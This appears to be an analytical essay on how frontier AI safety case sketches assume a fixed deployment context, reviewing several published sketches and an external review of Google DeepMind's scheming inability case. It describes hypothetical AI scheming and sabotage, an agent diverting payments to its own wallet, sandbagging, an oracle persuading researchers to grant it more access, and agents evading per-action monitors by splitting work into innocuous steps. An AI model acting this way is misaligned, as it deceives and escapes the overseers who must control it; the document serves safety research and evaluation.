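# The assumption of a fixed deployment context in frontier AI safety case sketches

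## What a safety case claims, and for which setting

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, often because regulators will not license an installation without one. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of this work is about whether a model is safe to release. It is less useful for the months after release, when the company gives the model new tools, builds it into new products and opens it to new users, but leaves the safety case unchanged. Anyone who still relies on the safety case then is assuming, knowingly or not, that the setting has stayed the same, an assumption called the fixed-context premise.

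*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Regulators began setting a goal and leaving the operator to show how the installation met it, instead of prescribing every design rule. Habli and colleagues admit that industries adopted the practice because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

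The definition of a safety case has always included the setting. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, under which the argument has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) makes the setting one of four components that every safety case needs. It calls this component scope, meaning the range of conditions under which the safety case holds. The other three are the objectives (what counts as safe enough), the arguments and the evidence.

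### Claims, argument steps and evidence

A safety case is structured as a tree. At the top is one broad claim that nobody could test directly. Argument steps break it into narrower sub-claims until those at the bottom are specific enough for a piece of evidence to settle. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from computer security. An upper claim is that the AI system cannot help cyberattackers. A claim near the bottom, with the test result as evidence, is that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks.

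Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on two kinds of argument step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, it supports the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk by arguing that the system poses none through each route on a list. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, it supports the claim that the system is bad at finding software vulnerabilities by showing that it failed a test of finding them. Decomposition also needs a claim that the list is complete, and substitution needs a claim that the test resembles the real task.

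A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument, which the writer has to answer before the case holds. If the test tasks were much tidier than real networks, that is a defeater for the substitution just described. Writers are supposed to list defeaters themselves, next to the claims they cast doubt on, so that a reviewer can see where the argument could fail.

### Why the published examples are sketches

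Much of the safety case work for frontier AI consists of sketches rather than full safety cases. A safety case sketch is a published outline or template meant to show how the argument could go, not to authorize a model's release. In 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, began producing sketches with outside partners for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing mainly on loss of human control.

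AISI did not claim high confidence in its safety case sketches. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knew how to make a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, so nobody could write a full and correct safety case. Every known approach to measuring or reducing the risk from very capable models rested on open scientific questions, so the writer of a sketch had to assume the results of experiments nobody had run. Researchers also disagreed about basic matters, such as whether capable models would try to subvert the measures meant to contain them. AISI still wanted detailed sketches, guesses included, because readers can find the flaws in a detailed argument more easily than in a general one.

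A sketch has no product to describe, so it would be unfair to fault it merely for saying little about its setting. Goemans and colleagues point out that an actual safety case would have to specify the deployment context further, for instance whether the release is staged or global, and whether users access the model through the developer's servers or can download it. The risk is that a developer who reuses a sketch's structure for a real product will also reuse its thin description of the setting.

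### What the deployment context consists of

The deployment context is the users, integrations, tool access and product surfaces with which a model operates, together with the oversight around it.

Users are everyone with access to the model, which might mean two hundred vetted bank employees or anyone with an email address. Integrations are the systems that the developer or a customer has connected to the model. An assistant connected to a hospital's records can read information it otherwise couldn't. Tool access means the functions the model may call, such as a web search or a bank transfer. A deployment surface is a channel through which people or programs reach the model, such as a chat app, a browser extension or an API (the interface that lets other software send it requests). Protections are often built into a single surface. For example, a filter in the chat app doesn't check requests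 sent through the API. Oversight includes activity logs and the staff who read them.

These parts overlap in practice. For example, a calendar connection is an integration if the model can only read appointments, but it is also a tool if the model can create them.

An affordance is something the system can do because of its surroundings, such as running code, sending email or keeping memory from one session to the next. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish affordances from permissions, the authorisations that govern how the system may use them. If an assistant has an email connection, which is an affordance, its permissions determine whether it may send messages or only save drafts. They use "deployment context" more narrowly, for the use case and its environment, and treat affordances and permissions separately. The distinction is useful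 when a safety case mentions a tool but not the limits on it.

A scaffold is the software around a model that assembles its prompts, calls tools, stores memory and chains its steps. The model itself is a fixed set of learned numbers, called weights, and on its own it only turns input into output. A better scaffold can turn a model that answers questions into a system that works on a task for hours, without changing the weights.

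### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four families. Two of them, trustworthiness (the system could do harm but reliably behaves well) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for it), depend largely on research that does not exist yet. The other two rely on the deployment context in different ways.

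An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. In Clymer and colleagues' version, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) first lists the ways an unrestricted model could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. Developers train the model to do those tasks, and it still fails. In principle, this argument hardly depends on context, because it covers any realistic setting, including unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. But the tests do depend on context, because they are run with a particular scaffold and set of tools, and Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for any given task. They suggest either arguing that scaffolds will improve too little to matter or monitoring the improvements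 and reassessing.

A safeguard argument is that a capable system is safe because protective measures keep the harm unlikely. Clymer and colleagues call their version of it "control". The measures might include filters, monitoring, account bans or isolation from the internet, and the evidence is typically a red team's failure to get past them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the main published example for deliberate misuse, adds an estimate of uplift, the extra help that bad actors would get from the model. It describes the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The deployment context is part of a safeguard argument from the start. A monitoring system protects the traffic that passes through it, at the volume its reviewers can handle, against the kind of attacker the red team imitated. If the traffic, the volume or the kind of attacker changes,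 the red team's result may no longer apply.

### The premise, stated exactly

Let M be the model and D0 the baseline context, that is, the deployment context on record at the time the developer approved the safety case. Let D1 be the context some months later. The evidence comes from D0. The person who has to decide whether the product may stay on the market lives in D1, and reasons like this:

1. Model M is safe in D0.
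2. D1 is the same as D0.
3. Therefore model M is safe in D1.

The second line is the fixed-context premise, which the inference needs to be valid. Without it, the argument is only a true statement about a setting that may no longer exist.

Read literally, the second line is false for almost any live product, since the user population alone changes from week to week. But the argument needs only a weaker premise. Suppose R(M, D) is the risk from model M in context D, and T is the highest risk the safety case accepts. The evidence shows that R(M, D0) is at or below T. For the conclusion to carry over to D1, the increase in risk, R(M, D1) − R(M, D0), must not exceed T − R(M, D0), the margin left by the original case. Few AI safety cases could give numbers for these terms. Goemans and colleagues deliberately chose a threshold in words because they did not think anyone could reliably measure frontier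 AI risk against a numerical one. Even without numbers, someone still has to explain why the differences between D0 and D1 are too small, or of the wrong kind, to matter.

In the terms of Goemans and colleagues, the move from D0 to D1 is a substitution, and the premise is its side-claim. Unlike the other substitutions in a safety case, this one is usually made mentally by the reader after the diagram is finished, so a reviewer can check every step on the page without encountering it.

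A hypothetical company launches a chat assistant that can only reply to users' messages. Testers ask it to help a novice break into a company network. It writes plausible attack code that doesn't run. The assistant doesn't receive the error messages, and the novices can't fix the code themselves, so the safety case concludes that the assistant gives novice attackers no serious help. Four months later, the company adds code execution and email without changing the model's weights. The assistant can now run its code, use the errors to correct it, and send the result to a target. The test result still supports the claim that M is safe in D0, the original chat-only setting, but it gives no reason to believe that M is safe in D1, the setting with the new tools. The assistant might still fail to help novices in D1, but nobody has tested it there.

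Safeguards in the same product have a similar problem. If the company's filter inspects the replies that appear on the user's screen, it may not check an email sent through a tool call.

Older industries could often assume that a system and its setting would stay fixed. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contrast AI systems with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. AI systems keep changing through further training, new data and wider tool access, and when a business builds on another company's model, that model may change without notice. Lee and colleagues conclude that such changes invalidate static evidence. That is a little too strong as a general rule, since some changes are harmless, but anyone who wants to keep using the old evidence must show that it still applies.

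Safety engineers have criticised how the frontier AI literature treats deployment. Habli and colleagues observe that its arguments concern a model's capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that it focuses on the moment of deployment, whereas a safety case should run from the start of development to decommissioning. The criticism is fair about the literature's emphasis but less so about its principles, since Buhl, Sett and colleagues had already called the safety case a living document that the developer should keep updating after release.

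### Three forms of the premise

A safety case can leave the premise unstated, so that the reader sees tests and a conclusion but has to guess the setting. For example, Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no statement of whether "the model" included a scaffold, long-term memory or tools. Without a stated premise, nobody can tell whether the context has changed, because there is no D0 to compare it with.

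A document may also state the premise without limits, as in "We assume that users reach the model through the public API." This is an improvement, since a reader can check the premise against the current product. But the reader can't tell how much the deployment can change before the argument fails, and nobody is required to check for changes. A time limit only partly solves this. Clymer and colleagues attach each safety case to a deployment window, a fixed period after which evaluators must reassess, but a developer can add an email tool in the second week of a one-year window.

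The premise is most useful when it includes limits and triggers. A trigger is a date, event or measured value that requires the developer to re-examine the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues ask for something similar. They say the scope should list which changes to the system or its deployment the safety case covers and which require an updated safety case.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write product code. The safety case's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The model version, scaffold and set of permissions define the agent's configuration. Updating any of these triggers a new validation, and until the agent passes, it may propose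 code changes but not merge them. Barrett and colleagues also list added tools, memory and scaffolding as an open, high-severity defeater of the case's inability argument.

The example is unfinished, and most of its evidence is still to come. Its limits cover only part of the deployment context. None of the three items addresses a change in who gives the agent its instructions. The agent would lose its merge rights under a new scaffold until it passed validation again, but it would keep them if it were opened to a hundred new contractors, with the same permissions.

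## Finding the premise in published sketches

Writers of safety case sketches seldom label the fixed-context premise. It tends to lie in pieces, with part of it in a definition, part in the description of a test and part in a claim that monitoring will carry on working. AISI wanted its sketches in public so that companies, academics and civil society could inspect them and build on them. Before doing so, a reader can usually find the pieces of the premise in four steps:

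1. Look for a placeholder or a broad label where the description of the deployment should be, such as "deployment Y", "if deployed" or "internal use".
2. Write down the scaffold, the tools and the other affordances that the model had in the evaluations.
3. List every claim that mentions users, attackers, reviewers or monitoring.
4. For each item found, look for what the writers want done when it changes, and check which claim that plan supports.

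The second half of step 4 is easy to skip. A sketch can include a sensible plan for handling change that supports only one claim, while the most likely changes would weaken a different claim.

Three of the main sketches date from November 2024 and three from May 2025.

### Placeholders and broad labels

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) has the plainest placeholder for a deployment context. Its top claim, as quoted in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, is that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if the model had misaligned goals. Letters like these are normal in a template, but Phuong and colleagues support the claim with tests of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a reader can fill in X. The only description of Y is the phrase "internal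 deployment", which could mean one research lab or all of Google.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also uses a letter, D, for the deployment context, but then describes that context in detail. The sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. Before any training, the company has to specify the deployment. It will run two copies of the system. One, the oracle, answers researchers' questions but can't run code, and the company logs and monitors the conversations. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, say 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the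 data centre. This is enough detail for a reader to compare a later version of the deployment with the original line by line.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) is nearly as specific. It defines scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Its example is an agent that builds training datasets at an AI company, such as one for a partner's model that turns invoices into spreadsheets. A restricted number of employees use the agent, which can run code in a sandbox, call other models, and read the company's code repositories and Slack messages, but has no direct, unrestricted internet access. In the example, the agent can do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work on its own. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues expected AI companies to have such agents by early 2026.

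The cyber inability template of Goemans and colleagues uses broader wording, claiming that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk "if deployed". They leave the method of deployment to a real safety case, but it affects how much of the future the argument must cover. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded and copied. A safety case for a downloadable model therefore has to cover future tools and uses that the developer will have no chance to approve.

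A label can also be broad on purpose. Buhl, Sett and colleagues illustrated an early inability argument with a system in widespread deployment, where many users can interact with it in an open-ended way. A new group of users would still fit that description. But the evidence then has to cover all users, and "widespread" doesn't specify which tools the system has.

### The setting of the tests

For an inability argument, the description of the tests is often a better guide to the fixed context than the description of the product. Goemans and colleagues define a "Realistic Setting" for testing as the prompts, the practical and typical enhancements (such as scaffolding or further training), and the affordances (such as internet access and a computing budget) that people may use with the system. The effort required of testers depends on the attacker they have in mind, and limited effort may be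 enough for a novice. For the most demanding standard, testers give the model tools such as a web browser, build an agent scaffold around it, train it on relevant data, and keep improving all of this until the gains tail off.

This approach allows for some later changes to the product. If testers gave a chat assistant a browser and it still failed at the harmful task, the developer can later add a similar browser and keep relying on that evidence. Goemans and colleagues also want separate tests for an attacker who builds an agent around the model with public software, so the evidence should cover some scaffolds that the developer never wrote. A reader can compare the affordances in the tests with those in the current product, and the inability argument has a gap wherever the product has affordances that the tests lacked.

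The remaining assumption is that the best scaffold known to the testers will still be among the best after release, but it may be mediocre within months. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators track new techniques through public leaderboards for AI agents, though they admit that some people have reasons to hide theirs. They also propose setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that a modest improvement after release does not make the model dangerous, but they do not quantify this margin.

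Balesni and colleagues make a similar assumption explicit. They require testers either to bring out nearly the best performance the system is capable of, or to know how to extrapolate to it, for instance by forecasting how elicitation techniques will improve. They consider the methods for doing this immature.

Their account of scheming also shows a less obvious way that a test can depend on the product. They distinguish visible scheming reasoning, which a monitor can easily spot in the model's output, from hidden reasoning, which leaves no visible trace in the current deployment setting. One of their examples of hidden reasoning is a model with a scratchpad that nobody monitors. If a company stopped monitoring the scratchpad to save money, reasoning that had been visible would become hidden, even though the model's capabilities had not changed. An argument that the model can't scheme without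 detection would then fail, and rerunning the old capability tests might not reveal why.

Balesni and colleagues also warn against relying on missing affordances, because a highly autonomous system might obtain one that nobody meant to give it. The statement "The agent has no internet access" is therefore partly a claim about security and needs its own evidence.

In the worked example, which uses invented results, both inability arguments fail. The model can do much of the reasoning that scheming requires. When testers simulate the deployment and tell the agent to tamper with a dataset so that payments go to its own cryptocurrency wallet, it succeeds about half the time. The safety case has to rely on monitoring and human review instead. Supporting evidence comes from 1,000 staged temptations, in which the agent behaves well 99.9% of the time. That figure means little unless the staged situations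 represent those the agent will meet in use. If the company later gives the agent access to payment systems, it will meet temptations that the tests may not have covered.

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), written by Roger Grosse for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, relies on a stronger resemblance between testing and use. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, is a tier in Anthropic's safety policy for models more dangerous than those that existed at the time. Grosse sketched three arguments, based on inspecting the model's internals, controlling the model and analysing its incentives, and conceded that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. In the control sketch, the developer generates test situations that the model cannot distinguish from the "genuine deployment distribution", meaning the mix of situations it meets in real use. This effectively assumes a fixed deployment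 context. If the product gains an email tool, the test situations no longer match real use until somebody updates them.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that the control sketch requires more than necessary. In a control evaluation, a red team tries to defeat the safeguards, so if the commenter is right, the developer does not have to convince the model that the test situations are real. The red team would still need the deployed model's affordances, because a test without email can't reveal an attack by email.

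### Claims about users and oversight

Assumptions about users often appear as descriptions of attackers. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the main example concerns a "Technical Non-Expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. This person has up to $1,000, several weeks, and access to commercial AI models and basic AI tools. The whole risk model depends on this definition, which appears in an appendix. If commercial AI tools improve, the same person becomes a stronger attacker on the same budget, even if the developer and its customers change nothing.

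*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* also focuses on novice attackers, here with less than $30,000. The product is an AI assistant that users access through an API. The hypothetical developer claims that the red team is, on average, more competent than real novices and that its test requests represent what real novices would ask. It also claims that the safeguards in the test are, if anything, weaker than those in the product. All three claims can become false without any change to the model. For example, a new way to access the model might lack the identity checks that make it hard for banned users to return, and the old test would then overstate the protection.

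The same example also claims that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards for as long as the assistant is deployed, which comes very close to stating the fixed-context premise. The evidence is the developer's procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. This reasonably supports the claim that nobody will switch off a filter, but it doesn't address the possibility that the developer will open a second route to the assistant that bypasses the filter. The risk estimate also assumes a fixed number of misuse attempts per year, so the developer would need a new estimate for a launch that brings in many more novices, even if every safeguard works as before.

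Balesni and colleagues assume that people using the deployed model have no incentive to look for situations that would make it develop harmful goals. This assumption is easy to miss, but their tests, which tempt the model to misbehave, count as evidence only if it holds. A handful of employees making datasets for business partners probably have no such incentive. Opening the agent to the public would weaken the argument, even without any new tools, because members of the public look for such situations for fun.

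In Google DeepMind's safety case, the inability argument relies on an assumption about oversight. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Phuong and colleagues argue that human employees under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. They infer that an AI system under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so, and their tests are meant to show that the model lacks it. How much stealth the model would need therefore depends on how closely people watch it. If the company lets the model merge code that no one reviews, sabotage could succeed with less stealth, and the same poor score on the stealth tests would be less reassuring.

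Buhl, Pfau and colleagues include the possibility that the oracle will persuade researchers to give it more affordances in their list of threats. This complicates any plan for managing change, because the request for a change could itself be the oracle's attack, whereas most writers treat a change of context as something the company decides on and then assesses. A sound safety case for the oracle would need someone other than the researchers who talk to it to approve new access.

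### What the writers say about later change

Goemans and colleagues plan for change with surprising care for such an early template. The developer monitors the system, how people use it, and cyberattacks more widely. A revision protocol sets out how to update the safety case when the context changes, and an emergency protocol sets out how to take the system offline. They also list two defeaters: harm might happen faster than monitoring can detect it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its product. They leave several questions for further research, including how to update safety assessments as new evidence arrives.

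The template divides cyber risk into novel attacks, which testers can't foresee, and conventional ones, which they can test for. Monitoring and the two protocols support only the claim about novel attacks. The claim about conventional attacks relies on the capability tests. If the developer adds an email tool that makes ordinary phishing much easier, the change weakens the claim about conventional attacks, which has no revision protocol attached to it. A developer who uses the template can close this gap by attaching the revision protocol to the top claim, so that it covers both kinds of attack.

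Google DeepMind limits how far its safety conclusions extend to new models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that Phuong and colleagues extend their conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months. Under a similar rule in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will too. Both rules give readers some idea of when the evidence becomes out of date as models improve, but neither covers the use of the same model in a new product.

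Balesni and colleagues claim that their agent poses no unacceptable risk during a lifetime of one year. Their outline of the case requires that, for that year, the agent's capabilities not increase significantly, its alignment properties remain consistent, and the monitoring, human review and shutdown process keep working. Elsewhere they add that nobody may modify the model in a way that makes scheming more likely. Few sketches state the premise so openly. Balesni and colleagues don't explain, though, why a year is the right period or what the company should do at the end of it.

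They doubt that all of this will hold by itself, because reviewers lose vigilance after months without an incident and the deployment environment may change in ways that create new vulnerabilities. They recommend regular simulated attacks to keep reviewers alert. The red team can also keep proposing attacks after release, and an independent judge decides whether a proposal is serious enough to pause or restrict the deployment. This gives the case a real trigger, but it depends on the red team thinking of the right attack. A red team that hasn't heard about a new integration is unlikely to think of attacking through it.

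Buhl, Pfau and colleagues explain most clearly why the context matters, because they include it in their calculation. Their argument requires a low-stakes context, in which a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most damage any single decision can do and k the delay before the company retrains the system on its recent behaviour. The context is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, then grows at most in proportion to ρk√T. This limit would rise if the company connected the data centre to the outside world, which would raise ρ, or retrained the system less often, which would raise k.

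The reasoning is simpler for a single run in the data centre. Let ε be the share of the agent's actions that are bad, n the total number of actions, and Z the smallest number of bad actions that could add up to successful sabotage. The agent takes εn bad actions on average, and this number has to be well below Z.

This can fail simply because the company lets the agent work longer between resets. Suppose the agent takes 20,000 actions in a 12-hour run, one in 1,000 of them is bad, and sabotage takes at least 100 bad actions. The average run has 20 bad actions, well below 100. If the company extends the runs to three days, the agent takes 120,000 actions, of which about 120 are bad. That is more than the minimum for sabotage, even though the model is no worse and has no new tools.

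Buhl, Pfau and colleagues allow for the agent's questions to change during deployment and rely on continued retraining to keep its error rate down. This replaces part of the fixed-context premise with a mechanism. But retraining may also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do harm and Z falls, which they list as a defeater. They also list the possibilities that staff might not follow the deployment rules, and that the agent might interfere with the resets or spread subtle sabotage over many runs. They say that two of their four main claims fail in a high-stakes context, where even a few errors could do great harm. These are the claims that the error rate will stay low during deployment and that the remaining errors are tolerable.

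The developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* does the most to respond to changes after deployment. Its red team keeps attacking the safeguards after release and adjusts to changing deployment conditions. The team searches the internet for new jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's safeguards) and may buy them on black markets. If the results suggest that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The one-month limit is a placeholder, but it can be checked against one simulation in the example, where a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Risk then takes three months to reach the threshold because novices need time to carry out their plans. A one-month response would be fast enough in that case, but too slow for a harm that takes only days to carry out.

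This process can still miss a new route to harm. The developer tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and experts use the results to decide which route the safeguards need to block. After release, the continuous tests measure only how hard the safeguards are to evade. A new code tool could open a second route while the red team kept reporting, correctly, that the first was well guarded. The example's conclusion calls a safety case an ongoing process and asks developers to revisit their threat models, but the three operating policies don't specify when to repeat the capability tests.

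### What followed the 2024 sketches

When the 2024 sketches were written, companies relied mainly on inability arguments. Goemans and colleagues chose this kind of argument partly because developers of current systems were already using it, explicitly or not. In May 2025, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* started with an assistant too capable for an inability argument, and cited Anthropic's decision to activate stronger safeguards for its latest model. This shift makes the fixed-context premise harder to defend, because safeguards depend more on the deployment context than thorough inability tests do.

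Companies also began to assess real deployments. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) described Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Work on a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Balesni and colleagues could simply state who used their agent and what it could reach, because they had made it up, but in a working company those facts are scattered across many teams and some will be out of date by the time anyone has collected them.

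Methods for writing safety cases have begun to address change after release. The reusable templates that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026 include one for systems that keep evolving, with a pattern for managing updates and redeployment. In the 2024 sketches, such change was mostly an assumption or a defeater. A writer who uses the template for evolving systems has to make an argument about it.

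### The sketches compared

In the last column, "named" means the reason for reopening the case is stated in the sketch, and "implied" means it follows from the sketch's argument.

| Sketch | What stays fixed | Do the writers state it? | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability template, Goemans and colleagues | Attackers' skills, budget and tools; the best scaffolds known to the testers | Yes, in the definitions and test methods, but with no specific deployment | Named: novel attacks or a changed threat landscape. Implied: tools or scaffolds stronger than those in the tests |
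| Scheming case, Balesni and colleagues | A few internal users; limited tools; stable capabilities, alignment and monitoring for one year | Yes, as assumptions in the outline | Named: a serious new attack from the red team. Implied: wider access, new tools or the end of the year |
| Control sketch in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* | The mix of situations the model meets in real use | Yes, as a match between simulation and deployment | Implied: new uses or tools that the simulation does not reproduce |
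| Google DeepMind's stealth and situational awareness case, as reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | Internal deployment under default oversight | Only as a label | Named: four months, or a model beyond the immediate successors. Implied: weaker oversight or external users |
| Debate sketch, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | An offline data centre, short runs, regular resets and frequent retraining | Yes, in detail | Named: a high-stakes context. Implied: longer runs, slower retraining or an outside connection |
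| *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* | API access, safeguards, novice attackers and a steady number of attempts | Yes, across several claims and assumptions | Named: a forecast that risk will exceed the threshold. Implied: new tools, many more users or a surface with weaker safeguards |

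## What an external review of Google DeepMind's safety case found

Of the six sketches, only Google DeepMind's is based on tests of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026 a team of outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which covers the argument step by step. They judged it as if a company were using it to decide on a deployment, and many of their criticisms concern the deployment context.

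Phuong and colleagues argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were both as stealthy as the most skilled humans and at least basically situationally aware, meaning able to learn about its own circumstances and use what it learns. They argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

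### How the reviewers worked

Stephen Barrett of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce led the project and developed the method with Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, a total of roughly four person-months. Some of them had not worked on safety cases before. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

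The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. Under this method, no credible doubt that could change the conclusion should remain by the end. The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid groupthink, and noted their doubts. They then modelled the system, worked out how it might cause harm, looked for defeaters at every step and weighed the test results. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

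The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to favour evidence that supports it. A review like this will always find faults, so the number of faults matters less than whether any of them would change a decision. The reviewers also had limited contact with Google DeepMind, which may have hazard records or oversight plans that it did not publish, so they could only report that they had not seen any.

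### An undefined system in an undefined setting

The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model X" meant the weights alone or the whole system around them. Phuong and colleagues also did not specify how much the model could do without human approval, which tools and internal systems it could use, how many copies would run, or what would happen when the company updated it. The reviewers therefore drew up their own model of the system, with eleven components. By their account, Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

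That criticism is a little unfair, because Gemini ran as an agent on a Linux system in the awareness tests and could edit files, which takes at least a simple scaffold. The real gap is between that scaffold and the ones Google's employees use, and outsiders can't judge its size without a description of the employees' scaffolds.

The reviewers point out that many copies of a model, each with only the access its job requires, might together have something close to an administrator's access to the whole network. Companies design their oversight with a lone human insider in mind. If the safety case doesn't record how many copies are running, an increase from fifty to fifty thousand won't count as a change.

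"Internal deployment" is just as vague, since Google as a whole has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Google Cloud. If the company approved the model for Google DeepMind's researchers and the Chrome team started using it three months later, the model would be helping to write software that billions of people use, which would give it far more opportunity for sabotage. "Internal deployment" would still describe this use correctly, so a reviewer who compared the product with the safety case would find no difference.

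The reviewers also had to define severe harm, since the safety case doesn't. They chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a threshold like this, nobody can say how much extra risk from a new tool or team would be too much.

### What a scaffold can supply

The reviewers' best argument is that the model itself does not need to have all the awareness and stealth that the harm requires.

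Most of the awareness tests check whether the model discovers something about its environment and acts on it. In everyday use, the scaffold may provide such facts to a model that would never have found them by itself. The system prompt may name the project, a retrieved document may describe how monitoring works, and a memory store may carry details from one session to the next. Each session would reveal little, but over several weeks an agent could build up a fairly complete picture of its surroundings.

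A scaffold can hide what an agent is doing by splitting a long job into small actions, such as reading a file, calling an API or changing a setting. If monitors check each action separately, each may look harmless, even though the sequence gives the agent a privileged position in the network. The model then needs less skill at concealment than the safety case assumes.

If harm takes a certain level of awareness and the scaffold provides part of it, the model needs only the rest. A model that tests below the full level may still have the part it needs. Adding memory to an agent could therefore weaken the safety case even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

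The reviewers arrived at this by brainstorming and analysis, and did not test a scaffolded agent inside a company. They probably also overestimate how much the scaffold contributes to stealth, because in most agents the model still has to choose a harmful sequence of innocent-looking steps. But Google DeepMind claimed that the model "in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, so it needs to show that the scaffold doesn't supply the capabilities the model lacks.

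Some of the reviewers' routes to harm don't require stealth or awareness. In one, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent has to be good at hacking and long-term planning, though stealth and awareness would also help. The safety case fails here because of carelessly chosen permissions, even though all its test results are correct.

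### How far the test results carry

Only two of the five stealth tests gave the reviewers much useful evidence. In one, the model has to do something subversive and then hide the evidence. In the other, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring program misses it. A model with the stealth of a top human should do well at both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't. The remaining tests are harder to interpret. Poor planning alone might cause a model to fail a long strategic task. In another test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, but that has more to do with persuasion than stealth.

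In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, and the reviewers count only about three distinct tests in all. Most of the tests take place in a single session, so they miss awareness that builds up in memory over many sessions. The reviewers also found no measures against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

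For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the same abilities in deployment. Much of the difference comes from what the tests left out, including tools, memory, permissions and monitors.

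These grades are the judgements of two reviewers, who found the exercise valuable but did not find the grades directly useful. The reasons for the grades are more persuasive because anyone can check them against the list of tests.

### Oversight that a customer does not get

The reviewers dispute the claim that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, relying mainly on two software failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million.

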